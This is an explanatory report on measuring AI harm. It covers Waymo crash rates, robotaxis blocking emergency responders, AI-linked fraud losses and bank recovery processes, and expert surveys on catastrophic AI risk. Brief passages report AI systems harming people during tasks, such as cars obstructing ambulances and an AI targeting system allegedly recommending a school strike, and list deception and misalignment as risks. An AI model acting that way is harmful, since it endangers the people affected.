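The total number of crashes more than doubled, from 34 to 80, while the rate per mile fell by 38%. In the 200.2 million miles between the two dates, the cars had about 46 such crashes, or 0.23 per million miles. If the rate had never changed, about 21 of the 80 crashes would have happened in the first 71.1 million miles, so chance is unlikely to explain the 34 that did. Easier roads don't explain much of the drop either, since the human benchmark barely changed (from 1.65 to 1.61). Better software is a plausible cause, though Waymo has also revised its methods over time.

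### Disputes over the benchmark and the data

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars without modern safety features. A robotaxi could beat that average and still be worse than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance data address the part of the objection about old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million robotaxi miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models.

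A comparison with professional drivers might be more relevant for a taxi service, but Waymo says no public data allow one across a wide range of outcomes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a smaller-scale 2024 study by Chen and Shladover that compared Waymo's crash rate with that of Uber drivers in San Francisco.

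Where and when the cars drive also affects the result. Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of these cities gets much snow, so the 82% reduction may not hold elsewhere, such as in Chicago in winter.

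The human injury rate is also adjusted upward because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and shows the same reduction, which supports the injury result. It also weakens the objection that Waymo has fewer injuries only because its cars often travel empty, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

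Hawkins, a transport journalist, reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Waymo answers that the crash counts come from mandatory federal reports and that anyone can download the figures and redo the analysis. This is a good answer on crashes but a weaker one on mileage, because the mileage figures come from the company. The serious-injury figure is the least reliable. Waymo classifies those crashes from police reports, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Only about three are on record, so three more would cut the reduction from 95% to 90%. The June 2025 rules may also have removed a few minor injuries from the record. NHTSA's summary of the rules says a company need not report a rear-end bump that leaves a passenger with a sore neck if nobody goes to hospital and the damage is under $1,000.

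*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids using company mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for all companies that file federal reports with the mix for human drivers. If robotaxis are especially good at avoiding intersection crashes, those should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The results point in the same direction as Waymo's, but crash shares can't establish how low the overall rate is.

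None of these objections comes close to reversing the result. The cars very probably have far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver on the same city streets, but the exact percentage is less certain than the intervals suggest.

### Why deaths take so many more miles

A rate is less precise when it is based on fewer events, and deaths are rare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At 1.3, average drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would cause about 3.5 deaths, compared with about 437 crashes that set off an airbag. Because of chance, the death count for a fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would fall anywhere from one to seven about 94% of the time.

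For researchers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that a fleet has halved the rate of some event, the fleet must drive far enough that average drivers would have produced about 26 of those events. That distance is 16 million miles for airbag crashes and 2 billion for deaths. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would take more than eight years to reach 2 billion. If the cars cut deaths by 80%, roughly 550 million miles would probably be enough. These figures are rough because the national death rate includes freeways and country roads.

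Waymo agrees that it can't yet test for a difference in deaths. It points instead to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but it can't reveal new ways a robotaxi might kill someone.

### The San Francisco blackout

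A robotaxi can do harm without hitting anything. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. Waymo said its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. But so many requests arrived at once that its remote staff fell behind, and cars stood still for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions.

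The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state utilities commission, describe how this affected emergency services. Firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a Waymo out of other crews' way. Another blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third obstructed a fire crew, and the dispatcher who called Waymo's emergency hotline was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers spent over two and a half hours on calls to that hotline, mostly waiting, on a day when they received about 40% more emergency calls than usual.

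The city had seen a smaller version of this in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response and the mayor had to text the company. The hotline was a preparedness measure, but Waymo had not staffed it to help many cars at once.

Most of the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. City officials admit that they can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and that staff were too busy to record many problems.

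A crash rate would miss nearly all of this. It also treats incidents as independent, but here one cause stopped cars across the city when firefighters and paramedics were busiest. Insurers call such losses correlated. The harm recorded that day was small compared with the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars have avoided, according to the company's benchmark. San Francisco officials worry more about what a larger fleet would do in a larger emergency, such as an earthquake that starts fires and closes evacuation routes.

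### Changes after the blackout, and whether they worked

Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross intersections with dark traffic lights more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, it added that it had trained its hotline staff further and begun to triage problems by urgency. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it has per car, or when it would add capacity, so outsiders can't judge whether the hotline could handle another power failure.

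Driverless cars continued to block emergency responders. Atherton lists a Waymo that reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March. In July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders, including cars that drove into active emergency scenes or failed to recognise flares and flashing lights. The agency called this a failure to handle ordinary conditions, since emergency scenes are not rare. It summoned the companies to explain their solutions.

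States have moved from making requests to setting rules. Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). California will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). That rule would cover a delay like the 40-minute one in December but not a 20-minute delay, which is already very long for a patient in cardiac arrest. San Francisco had asked for broader measures, including joint exercises with the companies and data on every stoppage.

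Floods are a better test of whether a fix worked, because they recurred. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in, and the flood swept it into a waterway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted all 3,791 of its cars the same day, keeping them away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding. Few industries could change every product in use so quickly. But the restrictions relied on anticipating floods, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

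A month later, robotaxis got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo told the AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, that the flooding had begun before the official flash flood advisory. It then halted service in five cities. When a storm approached the Bay Area on 18 November, Waymo reduced its fleet beforehand and then paused service at around 11 a.m., but one car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in an incident registry. Withdrawing cars probably limited the damage by exposing fewer of them to the storm, but it also leaves riders without the service in bad weather and doesn't help in a sudden flood.

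Waymo's record on closed freeway lanes is worse. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company had already recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred the cars from freeways, saying that three had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo issued another recall for the closed-lane problem days after the ban. It also says Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the problem, so the regulator acted on near misses, before any harm had entered the crash statistics.

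### What most other uses of AI lack

Invented citations in court filings drafted with AI are harder to measure as a rate than robotaxi crashes. Judges catch some of these citations, and a few of those cases reach the incident databases. But no law requires AI companies to report them, nobody publishes the number of filings that lawyers draft with AI, and there is no good record of how often lawyers misquoted cases before they used AI.

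Crashes are also unusually easy to observe. They happen at a known time and place, sensors record them, and injured people usually notice at once.

Even among robotaxi companies, the complete set of records is unusual. NHTSA expects crash reports from 67 developers and operators of automated vehicles, but its order does not require them to report mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. Waymo also owns every car it recalled, so it could restrict them all in a day. The developer of an AI model that anyone can download cannot restrict the copies already in use.

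## AI-assisted fraud and the recovery of stolen money

Fraud is far more common than robotaxi crashes, but most cases cost too little to make the news, so databases built on press reports miss almost all of them. Atherton grouped 27 of the AI Incident Database's new entries for May to July 2026 under scams and impersonation. In one, criminals reportedly imitated a Washington man's daughter to extort $13,000. In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, or about 61 a day. Even the FBI can't calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many people criminals try to cheat.

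### Reported losses and missing victims

Americans report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses at $20.877 billion, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. About 85% of the 2025 total came from fraud, and the rest from crimes such as data breaches.

The average loss was $20,699 per complaint, but most people who file complaints lose little or nothing. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) notes that only about 256,000 of the nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024 involved any loss of money. In 2025, 18,589 people who reported crimes involving cryptocurrency lost more than $100,000 each. They were less than 2% of complainants but accounted for at least 9% of all reported losses.

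Many victims never file a complaint. The head of IC3 estimated that only 10% to 12% of American victims did so in 2016. Lukosiute and colleagues could not establish the basis for this figure, but it is close to a British estimate of 14%. The real total lost in 2025 would be about $209 billion if complaints captured 10% of the money, and $23 billion if they captured 90%. It is probably well below ten times the reported total, since people who lose a lot have more reason to report it. Reported losses can also overstate what victims finally lose, because victims usually report a loss when it happens and some later get money back.

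Changes in reporting could distort the trend too. If the share of losses that victims reported rose from 10% to 12% between 2022 and 2025, actual losses grew by 69%, not the 103% in the FBI's figures.

### How much of the loss involved AI

The FBI introduced a separate "AI Related" label in its 2025 figures, so there are no figures from earlier years to compare. The label covers 22,364 complaints (2.2% of all complaints) and $893 million in reported losses (4.3% of all losses).

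IC3 analysts label a complaint as AI-related if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. They don't test whether the fraud would have failed without AI. The label can miss fraud that used AI, because someone who spent weeks messaging a chatbot they believed was a person would not mention AI. It can also include fraud that didn't use AI, because someone who put money into a fake "AI trading platform" run entirely by humans probably would mention it.

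People lost more than $8.6 billion to investment scams, including $632 million in AI-related losses. The FBI takes the gap between these figures as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. That may be true, but the gap would also exist if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

The FBI's tables make it possible to compare average losses:

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
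|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $1,700 | $1,400 |
| Romance scams | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payment.

Across all types of crime, the average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, because costly investment scams make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Losses in AI-related complaints with a listed crime type totaled $799 million, about 20% more than the roughly $667 million expected if each loss had matched the average for its type. AI may not have caused even that 20% difference. Criminals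 may use their best tools on the richest targets, and people who lose more may write more detailed complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

AI could also increase the number of victims. The FBI describes investment scammers using it to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target. Complaints about investment scams rose by 52% between 2024 and 2025, while the average loss fell from about $137,100 to $118,500. AI would produce this pattern if it let scammers reach more people. But the FBI says that criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many of these scams with trafficked workers, and more workers would produce the same pattern.

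Estimates of total losses are too uncertain to show whether AI has increased cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, including spending on defence, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised the total by a fifth, or $100 billion a year, no one could detect the increase in figures this rough. They suggest watching for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software or changes in how many workers scam operations employ. They also point out that AI helps defenders, though mostly those with money to spend on security.

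The FBI's figures are good evidence that AI plays a part in many frauds, but weak evidence that it raises the loss per victim. They also can't show how many of the victims would have been defrauded without it.

### Forecasts for 2031

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts and other forecasters, asked in May and June 2026 how much cybercrime loss people would report to the FBI in future years. It asked for conditional forecasts under two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

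| AI progress | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

In a scenario of rapid AI progress, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more in 2031. Many respondents expected deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages to increase losses. Those with the highest forecasts argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders, because old computer systems and human habits are slow to change.

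The 2031 forecast is 52% higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. This gap is the experts' judgement about two imagined futures, at most one of which will happen, so nobody will be able to measure it directly. It leaves out some of the fraud that AI causes, because criminals use AI in the slow scenario too and the $46 billion already includes those losses. It might also reflect other differences between the two futures, such as how much money people have to lose or how readily they report a theft.

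Both forecasts imply slower growth than in recent years. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The slow forecast implies about 14% a year from 2025 to 2031, and the rapid one about 22%. The experts may be right that growth will slow, since losses have been doubling about every three years and growth that fast rarely lasts. But even their rapid forecast is not extreme, because if the recent pace continued, losses would reach about $86 billion in 2031, which is above the rapid median.

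### How banks freeze a stolen transfer

A bank transfer can sometimes be stopped after the victim has sent it. The FBI calls its procedure the Financial Fraud Kill Chain, and describes it in the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* and the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process*. It works like this:

1. The victim contacts their bank as soon as they discover the fraud. They ask it to recall the payment and to provide a letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank if the recall turns out to be a mistake.
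2. The victim files a complaint with IC3, giving the account numbers, date and amount.
3. Software forwards viable complaints to the FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which checks that each is complete and meets its thresholds.
4. If the money went to an American account, the team sends the details to a known contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. If the money has already moved and the team knows where, it sends requests to the next banks as well.
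5. If the money went abroad, the team passes the case to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN asks its counterpart in the other country to help stop the money and return it.

The team started this process for 3,900 incidents in 2025. Criminals had tried to steal $1.164 billion, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. For domestic transfers, banks froze 61% of the money. Subtracting domestic transfers from the total leaves about $331 million sent abroad, of which banks froze $172 million, or 52%.

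Victims may get back only part of the money that banks freeze. FinCEN (2026) reports that since 2015 its programme has helped stop $1.8 billion and recover just over $1 billion, or about 56% of the money stopped. If the same share applied to the 2025 international cases, victims would recover about 30% of what they sent.

The 58% rate also applies only to cases the team took on, which were about one in 260 complaints and involved nearly $300,000 on average. The money frozen equals about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year, partly because the process depends on a receiving bank and complaints involving cryptocurrency make up 54% of reported losses. Among AI-related complaints, cryptocurrency's share of losses is 74%, so the frauds most often linked to AI are among those where this process is least able to recover money.

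For some of these victims, a warning may help more than freezing the stolen money. An FBI operation called Level Up identifies people who are being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment scams and warns them. In 2025 it notified 3,780 victims, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. That figure depends on a guess about how much more they would have sent, though some cases are fairly clear, such as a woman who was about to sell her house to invest $500,000.

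### What delay does to the result

FinCEN says it is most likely to stop or recover a wire transfer if someone reports it to law enforcement within 72 hours. *The Financial Fraud Kill Chain*, a guide from the law firm Lewis Brisbois, says the conditions for using the process include that an international transfer be at least $50,000 and less than 72 hours old. It says recovery is far less likely after 72 hours.

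Delay reduces how much money can be recovered because criminals empty the receiving account. Suppose, for illustration, that they move half of the remaining money every 24 hours. A freeze after six hours would save 84% of the stolen money, and one after 72 hours would save 12.5%. The actual pace varies. When criminals take over a victim's bank account, they may send 50 or more payments to different accounts at once, which gives investigators many more accounts to freeze.

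The FBI's 58% figure combines cases with different delays, so it doesn't show how much less money is recovered with each hour lost. Individual cases show how arrangements made beforehand save time. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a criminal posing as their lawyers. They told their bank, and their real lawyers tried and failed to reach the receiving bank. After the buyers complained to IC3, the Recovery Asset Team contacted the receiving bank, which confirmed that the full amount was still there and on hold.

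Freezing an account after one fraud can also protect the next victim. In March 2025 the team had a bank freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from an elderly home buyer in Missouri. The following month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because the bank already knew about the account, it alerted the city's bank, which recalled the wire. The FBI chose these cases as success stories, so they show what a fast response can achieve, not what usually happens.

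### Britain's compulsory reimbursement rule

The kill chain begins only after the money has gone, but a British rule in force since 7 October 2024 gives banks a stronger reason to stop the payment. It covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. The sending and receiving banks must share the cost of reimbursing the victim, up to £85,000, so a bank that lets criminals open accounts bears part of the loss.

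Frontier Economics, a consultancy, evaluated the rule in 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the evaluation found a fall of about 21% in APP losses over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers. The saving of £73 million a year implies that losses fell from about £348 million to £275 million. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which made the rule, adds that there were nearly 35,000 fewer scams and that the firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most. One would expect this pattern if the incentive worked.

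Reimbursement only moves a loss from the victim to the banks, so the 21% fall in losses is the better measure of reduced harm. The share that victims got back also rose, from 54% to 65% across all claims, including those outside the rule. If those percentages apply to the money lost over Faster Payments, the amount that victims bore themselves fell by about 40%, from £160 million to £96 million.

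The regulator counted 438,300 claims in the rule's first 18 months, of which 301,500 were within its scope (PSR, 2026). Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and reimbursed £316 million, or 88% of the money lost. These figures imply an average loss of roughly £1,200 per claim in scope, far below the loss in a typical kill-chain case. The reimbursement rate for 2024 was 61%, but according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026), the two rates cover different sets of payments.

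A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that the regulator found no evidence of significant moral hazard, in which people take less care because they expect a refund, or invent scams to claim one. The regulator also found no evidence of firms leaving the market. Firms had rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer was careless, which could mean that customers are careful or that carelessness is hard to prove.

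Banks also face higher costs, and their extra checks delay some legitimate payments. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found limited evidence of serious wider harm from these checks and concluded that most firms could absorb the costs in the short term. The long-term effects on competition are uncertain.

Criminals may also have moved to kinds of payment that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* concludes that the fall in fraud probably outweighed both this shift and the costs to firms. But it also puts reported losses from all kinds of fraud at £1.3 billion in 2025, so the £73 million saving is a reduction of about 5%.

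The evaluation did not separate scams that used AI from the rest. The rule applies either way, so a victim can claim a refund without knowing whether the voice on the phone was cloned. If AI makes scams more convincing, banks will owe more in refunds and have more reason to invest in stopping scams.

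## Two expert surveys on major AI harm before 2030 and 2050

Records of crashes and fraud are little help in estimating the chance of an AI disaster that kills dozens of people or costs $100 billion, because there have been so few possible examples. Researchers have instead asked experts for probabilities, and two large surveys reported results in 2026. In one, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause major harm by 2050. In the other, experts gave each of 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Differences in what the researchers asked and how they averaged the answers explain much of why the 2030 figures sound far more alarming.

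### A 62% chance by 2050

The 62% comes from the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which also produced the forecasts of cybercrime losses. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this wave from 19 May to 10 June 2026, surveying AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) describes who took part in an earlier wave, which 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered in August and September 2025. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers.

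In Wave 9, panellists estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both estimated that such an event, if it happened, would have a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance of coming by 2035.

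Multiplying the two sets of answers gives the experts' overall chance for the earlier dates:

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16% by 2031

0.62 × 0.50 = 31% by 2035

For superforecasters, the same calculation gives about 18% and 35%. These are approximations, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. They also assume that the panellists' dates refer only to events before 2050, and the true figures would be somewhat higher if some panellists were thinking of later events too.

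The formula for the chance of at least one event can turn the 2050 forecast into a yearly rate. There are 24.5 years from mid-2026 to the end of 2050, so:

λ = −ln(1 − 0.62) / 24.5 ≈ 0.04

This is about 4% a year, or one such event every 25 years on average. The 2035 figure also gives about 4% a year, and the 2031 figure about 3%. Such a flat rate is a little surprising, because AI use is growing fast and the yearly rate would climb if the danger per use stayed the same. The experts may expect safety measures to keep up, or they may have chosen dates without working out the yearly rates they implied.

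Panellists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The damage from power cuts and cyberattacks depends heavily on how quickly service returns, so backups and manual procedures could keep some of these events below the threshold.

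### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The question's two thresholds differ greatly in severity. On the five-level severity scale, 50 deaths would be "substantial" harm and a $100 billion loss would be "catastrophic". Treating them as equal implies a value of $2 billion per death. The rules of Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on a site where people bet play money, count each death as $10 million. At that rate, 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million, or 1/200 of $100 billion.

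An event can therefore qualify much more easily through deaths than through financial losses, so the 62% is probably mostly a forecast of fatal accidents and attacks. A train crash caused by AI that killed 50 people would count, but an AI-caused cyberattack that cost $90 billion and killed nobody would not.

This makes the forecast hard to use in a budget. Suppose there is a 4% chance each year of an event that only just qualifies. If it qualifies through deaths, with each death valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $20 million a year. If it qualifies through damage, the expected loss is $4 billion a year. A government would prepare very differently for these two cases, and the panel's answer doesn't distinguish between them.

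### Whether the Minab school strike already counts

The forecast also depends on what "AI-driven" means, and an event that might qualify happened before the survey. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) puts the reported casualties at 150 to 175 and the number of children killed at 123 or more. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Even the lowest of these figures is three times the panel's threshold.

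AI's role is alleged but not established. In September, a Bloomberg investigation cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's account of the investigation, the officials said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan's headline goes further, saying that the Pentagon blamed AI. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg, the military's Maven system had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry at that point.

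AI could still be a cause even if a human made the final decision. Editors of the AI Incident Database use a but-for test, which here depends on whether the missiles would probably have hit the school without Maven. Human analysts working from the same outdated records might have chosen the same site, in which case the AI made no difference. But Erfan says the system was doing work that used to take analysts hours, and someone who spent hours on the site might have noticed that it was a school. The public evidence doesn't show which is more likely.

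Other forecasting questions have stricter rules and could have different answers about the same strike. One Manifold question is whether AI will be blamed for 1,000 deaths by 2035. It covers cases in which people follow a specific operational decision from an AI system and an account of the event cites that decision as a main cause. An AI system's target recommendation might meet that standard. Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts without betting, has questions about AI malfunctions. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post that compares such questions, explains that they exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as failing to monitor an AI system. If officers relied too much on Maven, the strike might be excluded.

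Panellists could have known about the strike's possible link to AI when they answered. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) covered it eight weeks before the survey opened, though Bloomberg's details came out only after the survey had closed. A panellist who thought the strike qualified, and that past events counted, should have answered 100%. The median of 62% suggests that most experts either didn't count the strike or thought the question was about the future. If a published inquiry named Maven as a main cause, some of them might revise their forecasts sharply even though AI had become no more dangerous.

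Since the strike, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has tightened its targeting process and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The military had not officially acknowledged responsibility when the article was published. An AI check could catch an error like this one if it used newer images than the original analysis, but it would probably repeat the mistake if it used the same outdated records.

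### A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

The panel also forecast a far larger disaster, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That would mean more than 800 million deaths. The panel used the same scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress as in its cybercrime forecasts. The median expert's answers were:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
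|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Although these probabilities are low, the catastrophe accounts for most of the expected deaths. Its 5% chance by 2050 is about a twelfth of the 62% chance of a major harm event, but it would kill at least 16 million times as many people as the smallest event that counts as major harm. Even the 1% forecast implies 8 million expected deaths. Nobody can check probabilities this small against past outcomes, so the expected toll is much less certain than the 62% estimate.

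To get a single figure, a government would need to know how likely each scenario is. If rapid progress had a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, with nothing in between, the overall chance by 2050 would be 1.8%. Critics pointed out that the Forecasting Research Institute had misreported the panel's early estimates for its progress scenarios, because the question had asked for predictions of how other people would later judge the pace of progress. The institute then revised its report, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

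Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI-related catastrophes. The institute also calculated the ratio of AI risk to total risk for each expert, and the median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some of the disagreement was again about attribution. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without AI is hard to imagine. Others thought that dangers unrelated to AI were substantial.

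Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and lead governments to impose protective rules in time. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This is about three times the 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031, so the experts seem to expect some government action before a large disaster. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count the suspension because the company had already released the models.

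### The Delphi study of 24 risks

The other survey, by Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. The researchers held rounds in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. To qualify, they needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

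Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. An expert who gave 20 points to the top level was estimating a 20% chance of catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

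They did this twice. "Business as usual" assumed that organisations and governments would continue their existing practices and add no new measures specific to AI. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumed that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
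|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or malfunction. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. The intervals show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how widely the experts disagreed or how close the average is to the truth.

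Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%. Three of them are in the table, and the other two were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed at 5% or higher. Saeri and colleagues caution that 10% is only a reference point for comparing risks, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it.

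The panel rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to these risks, but gave the most responsibility for reducing them to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. It rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, which suggests that emergency planning might matter most there.

### What "pragmatic mitigations" changed

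The experts expected mitigations to make a large difference. With mitigations, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values. These four estimates fell by between just over 40% and nearly 60% in relative terms, compared with about 39% for power centralisation. One panellist argued that power centralisation is hard to reverse by technical means because the organisations developing AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits.

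It is unclear which measures the experts had in mind, and the researchers acknowledge that these may have differed from one expert to another. One might have thought of better safety testing, which is prevention, and another of stronger backups for power grids, which is preparedness. The researchers kept the description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers. They didn't ask whether any particular measure would work.

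The drop was statistically significant for all 24 risks, but this is weak evidence that mitigations work. An expert who has just rated a risk under business as usual is unlikely to give a higher figure when told that people are making sensible efforts to reduce it. The size of the drop is also hard to interpret, because risks that start higher can fall further. Competitive dynamics may be a special case, because a scenario in which companies and governments make an effort to address AI risks may already assume that they have partly escaped the pressure to race.

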